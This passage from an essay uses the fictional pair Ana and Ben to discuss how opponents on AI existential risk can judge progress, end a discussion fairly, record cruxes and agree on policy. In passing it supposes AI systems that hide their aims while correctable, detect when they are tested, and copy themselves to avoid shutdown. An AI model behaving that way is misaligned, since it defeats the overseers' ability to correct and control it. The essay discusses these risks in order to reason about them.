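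But the two sides mostly share the background that arguing requires. Nearly everyone in the dispute thinks extinction would be terrible, accepts the results of well-run experiments, and is willing to express uncertainty as a probability. Skeptics have named demonstrations that would worry them, and the concerned have named discoveries that would reassure them. Christiano and Yudkowsky had a shared procedure when they bet on the Olympiad, and Christiano conceded when he lost. Two people who disagree about immortal souls couldn't do that. The disagreement comes closest to being deep over how far to trust a long theoretical argument about something that has never happened, but even there, people could check how such arguments have fared on other subjects. So the thesis gives Ana and Ben a reason to stop arguing about who has the better general outlook, but not to stop talking about AI.

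### Is the discussion stalled, or only slow?

If *p* is small for a stalled discussion and fairly large for a slow one, Ana and Ben need a way to tell during the discussion which kind they are having.

| What to watch | Slow | Stalled |
|---|---|---|
| New considerations | Someone still says "I hadn't thought of that" | Each can write the other's next reply |
| Summaries of the other's view | They need fewer corrections each time | The same correction keeps coming back |
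| The question | It gets narrower | It returns to the starting point, or changes whenever somebody loses a point |
| Credences in smaller claims | Some have moved | None have moved since the last check |

The table deliberately omits the main credence. In Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's model, people's estimates can stay the same for several rounds before they suddenly agree, so an unchanged main credence can't show that a discussion has stalled. Credences on smaller claims are more informative. Ben may still be at 0.1% after five hours, but if his estimate of the chance that safety tests would miss a hidden aim has risen from 10% to 40%, the discussion hasn't stalled.

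One of Soares's readers suggested measuring progress in units of "I hadn't considered that before". The same reader wanted people to separate counterarguments that were part of their original reasoning from those they had just thought of. If Ben answers each of Ana's points with an objection he has just invented, the discussion has stalled despite the new material, because she can refute every objection without addressing the reasons for his view.

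Other signs, such as tone and first impressions, are less reliable than they seem. People can learn from each other even while shouting, and months of polite discussion may teach them nothing. When Tan and colleagues asked people to read pairs of opening posts and guess which poster would later change their mind, they did no better than chance. Posters who changed their minds tended to write slightly more confidently and calmly, and to organize their posts better, but a computer model that used such clues did only a little better than chance. Ana can't tell from Ben's opening statement whether a discussion with him is worth five hours, so she has to talk with him for an hour or two to find out.

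She is more likely to judge this well if she sets a time limit in advance. Another of Soares's readers suggested saying so openly: "I have an appetite of about 10 hours for this conversation". At the start, Ana and Ben could each write down their credences in five or six smaller claims and a short summary of the other's position. After ten hours they would do it again and compare. If their credences in two of the claims have changed and the summaries have improved, another ten hours may be worthwhile. If nothing has changed except that they now agree on a test due next spring, they should write down what each of them expects it to show and stop until then, because talking won't bring the result sooner.

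## What do participants owe each other when they stop?

Suppose Ana and Ben stop after ten hours and wait for next spring's test. Ana thinks that she has proved her point about hidden aims and that Ben should admit it. Ben thinks she has had every chance to prove it and should drop it. The most detailed rules for this situation come from pragma-dialectics, a theory developed by the Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst. It describes how two people would argue if they wanted only to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits.

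Their ideal discussion has four stages. The protagonist defends a claim and the antagonist doubts it. In the confrontation stage, they find that they disagree. In the opening stage, they settle who will defend what, which facts they both accept and how they will check disputed steps. In the argumentation stage, they exchange arguments and criticisms, and in the concluding stage, they establish the result. Godden (2007), in *Commentary on Krabbe*, quotes the rule for the concluding stage. If the antagonist has conclusively attacked the claim, the protagonist must withdraw it. If the protagonist has conclusively defended it, the antagonist must withdraw the doubt. Otherwise, neither has to withdraw anything.

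These duties concern commitments, not beliefs, so Ana could withdraw a claim and still privately think it true. Suppose she claims that the risk is at least 10%, and Ben only doubts it. If her defense fails, she has to stop asserting the claim, but she doesn't have to accept that the risk is below 10%, because nobody has shown that. Ben's 0.1% is a separate claim, which he would have to defend in a second discussion with the roles reversed. If both defenses failed, both of them would have to withdraw their claims.

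A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has made a claim and can't skip that second discussion, though skeptics sometimes think they can. Godden cites the old adage "He who asserts must prove". One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study argued that the concerned have the burden of proof because they predict a break with the past, while skeptics can simply point out that nobody has ever built a technology able to kill everyone. That is a good reason for the concerned to go first, but to avoid the burden altogether, Ben would have to say that Ana hasn't established her figure and offer none of his own.

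### When the parties dispute the result

Whether a defense is conclusive depends on what the parties agreed in the opening stage. Krabbe (2007) spells out the definition in *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*. The antagonist may question any premise of an argument and any link between premises and conclusion. A questioned premise passes if both parties accepted it at the outset, if an agreed source or observation confirms it, or if the protagonist defends it with a further argument that passes in turn. A questioned link passes if the reasoning is valid, or if it correctly applies a form of argument that both parties allow. The defense is conclusive once everything the antagonist wanted to question has passed.

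An absolute standard would be useless, because almost no argument is beyond all criticism. Krabbe points out that somebody could even question the logic behind Euclid's proof that there is no greatest prime number. In *The Concluding Stage*, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009) compare the relative standard to Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers agree to accept certain basic statements for the time being so they can test a theory against them.

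Krabbe argues that under this standard, a discussion always produces a result once both parties have had their say. Each point Ben questioned has either passed an agreed test or failed to. But this holds only if he and Ana agreed on the tests, and people who argue about AI risk often haven't. Suppose Ana argues that a system with hidden aims would behave well for as long as its developers could correct it. When Ben questions this, she gives theoretical reasons, but he accepts only demonstrations in real systems. They never settled whether theory counts, so they disagree about whether her point has passed.

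If the participants argue about who is right, they return to the argumentation stage and will have to conclude the new argument too. If they don't argue about it, they have no result. As boys, Krabbe and his brother had a simpler procedure, in which whoever first remembered to state his opinion and shout "Bang!" won. They had to lengthen the formula to "Bang! Stop it! Period! No alterations!" after they found loopholes.

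Krabbe also discusses a textbook character, Mrs. Hans, whose department store is considering whether to employ former prisoners. She admits that she can't say anything more against the plan but says she still can't agree to it. Godden describes a similar but reasonable position, in which a person has run out of objections but still suspects that someone better informed, or better at arguing, could refute the claim. Ben could take this position on Ana's argument if he can name the kind of expert he has in mind and is willing to ask one. Mrs. Hans looks stubborn because she says only that her objections are insurmountable, without explaining them.

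Godden would also let people take back what they accepted in the opening stage. Suppose Ana and Ben agreed to trust a company's safety tests, and then learned that the company's AI could tell when it was being tested. If they had to keep to their agreement, they would reach a result that neither has any reason to believe. If they can't agree on how to check a step, they should record that their opening stage failed, and neither owes the other a retraction.

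The rules also have to prevent one party from dragging the discussion out. Krabbe would let either person propose to conclude, with a small fine for the proposer if the other declines. Godden worries that someone who is losing could decline forever, and would require each refusal to come with a contribution, such as a new doubt, new information or a point the two had left unsettled.

### Tapping out

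Most arguments about AI risk have no opening stage and nobody to collect fines. On LessWrong, people who want to leave a discussion can say that they are "tapping out". *Tapping Out*, by orthonormal, Grognor and Ruby, explains that people do this when they have made their points, have become too emotionally involved, or otherwise don't expect to add anything worthwhile. Someone who taps out neither accepts defeat nor claims victory, and has no right to the last word.

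"Tapping out" comes from martial arts, where a fighter slaps the ground or the opponent three times to stop, as *On Tapping Out* describes. Outsiders may therefore take it as a surrender. A commenter on *Leaving Orbit* considers "leaving orbit" a more neutral name for the same move. Ordinary phrases have problems too. An Econlib blogger warns that "one last point" invites another in reply, and that opponents pounce on any admission that one has nothing productive left to say. The blogger's solution is to say only "Impasse".

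The LessWrong user curi thinks these customs are too lenient. In *Rationally Ending Discussions*, curi complains that most discussions on the site stop at the key moment or earlier, and that people rarely explain why. Someone who starts to lose can disappear, and may not notice that losing was the reason. In curi's opinion, "I'm busy" is usually a polite way to say that the other person's messages aren't worth reading, since people who say it were also busy when they started.

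As a default, curi suggests that once each person has written at least three messages, anyone who wants to leave should explain why in a final message and read one reply. For longer discussions, curi proposes an "impasse chain". The person who wants to leave names the problem that makes it pointless to continue, and both try to solve it. If that attempt breaks down, they name what went wrong with it and discuss that instead. After five such steps, curi expects it to be obvious if only one of them is being reasonable.

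Commenters on the post disliked the idea of owing anyone this much. One argued that people need each other's agreement to start or continue a discussion, but not to stop, because not discussing is the default. Another said they might have an hour for a debate and would leave if it stretched to two or three. A third pointed out that other people can notice if somebody habitually leaves when they are losing. This commenter said curi had shown no such pattern, only individual cases in which nobody knew why the person had left. curi replied that this uncertainty was a large part of the problem. But curi also recognized that anyone who accepted a duty to satisfy the other person before leaving would spend the most time with the least reasonable opponents, because reasonable people let their opponents go.

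Leaving without explanation is weak evidence that someone has no answer to an objection, and even one honest sentence about why they are leaving would be more informative. Suppose that, after a strong objection, 40% of people who have no answer leave, and 30% of people who have one leave for unrelated reasons. If Ana thought it equally likely that Ben did or didn't have an answer, his departure should raise her credence that he had none only from 50% to 57%.

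How much anyone owes beyond that sentence depends on the responsibility they have taken on. A person who comments in passing owes nobody a reply. Someone who announces that critics have no answer to their argument has invited objections, and should respond to the good ones or link to a response. The head of an AI company who accepts a risk on everyone's behalf owes still more, because people who disagree still face that risk after they leave the discussion.

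### Arguments one can't refute

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), arguing that people may sometimes refuse to engage with an argument they can't refute. On his account, a person is open-minded toward an argument only if they would become less confident in their own view after spending time on the argument, finding every step compelling and failing to locate a flaw. But someone who knows that a claim is true can also know that arguments against it are misleading. People knew that things move long before anybody could explain what was wrong with Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. An amateur's failure to find a flaw is even weaker evidence that an argument is sound, because an amateur would often miss one.

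Fantl concludes that such a person shouldn't be open-minded toward the argument. They often shouldn't discuss it with a closed mind either, because their opponent will usually assume that they are willing to be persuaded, and it would be dishonest to go along with that assumption. So it is sometimes best not to have the discussion.

Some skeptics have a similar attitude to long arguments about AI. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had learned from academic philosophy not to trust argument much, because the field is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince their proponents and hardly anyone else. The commenter thought that an argument that fails to persuade a group of people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future.

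But Fantl's permission is for people who know they are right, and few participants in this dispute can claim to know what AI will do by 2100. If Ben claimed it anyway, Ana could too, and they could ignore each other with equal confidence. Knowledge can also be lost, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out about an older version of the puzzle. A person who hears a good enough counterargument may no longer know what they knew before, and then can't dismiss the counterargument on the ground that they know better.

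Ben can keep a weaker version of Fantl's permission. Suppose people can find an argument that he can't refute for nine in ten true claims of this kind, but also for six in ten false ones. Ana's argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise his probability from 0.1% to 0.15%. He doesn't have to adopt her 25% just because he can't refute her argument. He can also decline to spend another hour on it, as long as he says his reason is the time it would take and doesn't pretend to have refuted it.

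### What to believe after stopping

People who end a discussion have to decide whether to keep inquiring and what to believe in the meantime. The norms for these two decisions can easily conflict, as the philosopher Jane Friedman shows in "The Epistemic and the Zetetic" (2020; *zetetic* means "to do with inquiry"). She imagines going to the Chrysler Building to count its windows. The usual norms of belief allow her to form any belief that her evidence supports, and on the street she has evidence for plenty of other facts. But if she attends to all of them, she will lose count.

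Ana's reasons for ending the conversation are about time and cost, so they don't bear on how dangerous AI is. If her evidence supported 25% before she stopped, it supports 25% afterwards. And if she expects that ten more hours with Ben would bring her down to 20% on average, she should already be at 20%. (Whether his disagreement should move her is another matter, and it doesn't depend on whether they are still talking.)

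Stopping doesn't close the question either. In an earlier article, "Inquiry and Belief" (2019), Friedman argued that a person shouldn't inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. Critics reply that it can be sensible to check that the stove is off even if you believe it is. Even so, her principle helps distinguish two ways Ben could leave. He might go home firmly believing that AI won't cause a catastrophe, and not bother to read about the test in spring. Or he might go home with a credence of 0.1%, still consider the question open, and look up the result. Ana can't tell from his number which he is doing, so he should tell her.

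### What to write down

Godden asks whether people remain bound by what they granted after a discussion ends. If they don't, it is unclear how argument helps a society manage disagreement. If they do, the rules two people adopted for one conversation need some authority outside it. A written record partly solves this problem. Ben can still go back on a concession, but people will notice, and Ana can ask him what changed.

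| Entry | What Ana and Ben might write |
|---|---|
| Ana's view, written by Ben and corrected by Ana | Training can give AI systems aims that nobody intended and that tests fail to detect, and nobody would get a second try. Risk by 2100: 25% |
| Ben's view, written by Ana and corrected by Ben | Extinction would take many separate failures, and people would notice the early ones and respond. Risk by 2100: 0.1% |
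| Points granted | Ben now gives a 40% chance that tests would miss a hidden aim, up from 10%. Ana grants that a company could regain control of a system that can't copy itself |
| Remaining crux | Will independent evaluators find by the end of 2030 that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers and keep running while people try to shut it down? Ana: 30%. Ben: 2% |
| What would reopen the discussion | Such a finding, a surprise in next spring's test, or an argument that neither of them has heard |
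| Bet | Ben pays Ana $85 if evaluators find this by the deadline. Otherwise Ana pays Ben $15 |

Each participant writes the other's view because this exposes misunderstandings. Some participants in the 2023 study did this well. One concerned participant wrote that skeptics expect superintelligent AI "won't catch us completely by surprise", so people would have time for trial and error. A skeptic could endorse that summary. The skeptic Blake complained that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". That may be true, but it doesn't belong in the record because it diagnoses the group rather than describing what its members think.

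The bet is attractive to both, because Ana expects to gain $15 on average by her own credence and Ben expects to gain $13 by his. They should also write down beforehand how far the outcome would move them on the main question, because they will be tempted to decide this afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues left the equivalent question open for their own study, which is how much more people should trust one group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about the AI of 2030.

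### Acting without agreeing on the number

Governments and companies have to make decisions while Ana and Ben wait for evidence, and Ana and Ben may support the same ones. The skeptic in the 2023 study who called a 1% risk high was one of several who took small risks seriously. Another considered the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". The one who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death thought both were "too damn high". These were individual remarks, not survey results, and the last one wasn't about existential catastrophe.

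Rosenberg and colleagues also found that skeptics were much more likely than the concerned to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. Claire, a skeptic, listed the argument that people should prepare for the worst because they don't know what advanced AI will make possible. But she was naming the other side's best arguments, so her answer doesn't show that this one persuaded her.

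People who dismiss AI risk may therefore mean different things. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that it is usually unclear whether colleagues who dismiss the risk think it is negligible, or think people should ignore it even though it is not negligible. Ben and Ana can cooperate on some policies if Ben holds neither view.

Suppose they agree that an existential catastrophe would be as bad as losing a million units of some good. Requiring independent audits of AI companies would mean losing 20 units and would cut the risk by a tenth. Halting the development of more powerful systems for several years would mean losing 20,000 units and would cut the risk by half.

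| | Expected benefit to Ana (25%) | Expected benefit to Ben (0.1%) | Cost | Worth it above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 25,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.02% |
| A halt | 125,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 4% |

Ana and Ben should both support the audits, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 250. They need to settle that disagreement only for policies whose threshold lies between their estimates, such as the halt. The numbers are invented, and Ana and Ben could disagree about any of them. Ben might also refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He would then need another reason to want audits, such as catching security flaws that criminals could exploit.

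### The authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two groups with very different expectations of AI have tried something like this in public. Each published a widely read essay in April 2025. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, described a future in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the "AI 2027" side, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground.

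In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at CSET. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, drafted a statement of what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. It appeared that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) and set out eleven points of agreement.

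Five of the points are forecasts. For example, Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that AI able to do virtually everything people can do will probably not arrive before 2029. "AI 2027" only barely agrees on the date, since its authors' median dates for such AI are 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But they grant that if such AI did arrive within a decade, it would not be a normal technology.

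The other six points are about policy, and nobody had to change their forecast for 2035 to agree on them. Both groups think that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that current systems shouldn't control data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

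This kind of agreement has limits. The two groups want alignment research for partly different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it one helpful safeguard among several, while "AI 2027" predicts that the other safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two groups could therefore both support audits and then disagree about whether an auditor should be able to stop a release. Opponents can also agree on a forecast and both be wrong. For example, if AI discovers new science independently before 2029, all five authors will have been wrong.

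The "AI 2027" side has since asked for more. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The joint statement included transparency but not the delay. People who disagree about the risk are likely to judge the delay differently, as with the halt in Ana and Ben's table.

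Ana and Ben might still agree to a halt that takes effect only if evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Suppose they have the median views from the 2023 study. Ben then gives this finding a 1% chance, and would raise his estimate of the risk to 1% if evaluators reported it. Even then, he would lose 20,000 units from the halt and gain only 5,000, but he thinks the finding is so unlikely that he expects to lose only 150 units by agreeing now. Ana gives the finding a 25% chance and would still put the risk at 25%, so she expects to gain about 26,000. She can easily offer him something worth more than 150 units in return, such as her support for a policy he cares about. But if evaluators did report the finding, Ben would want to back out, so he and Ana would need a contract or a law to hold him to the agreement.
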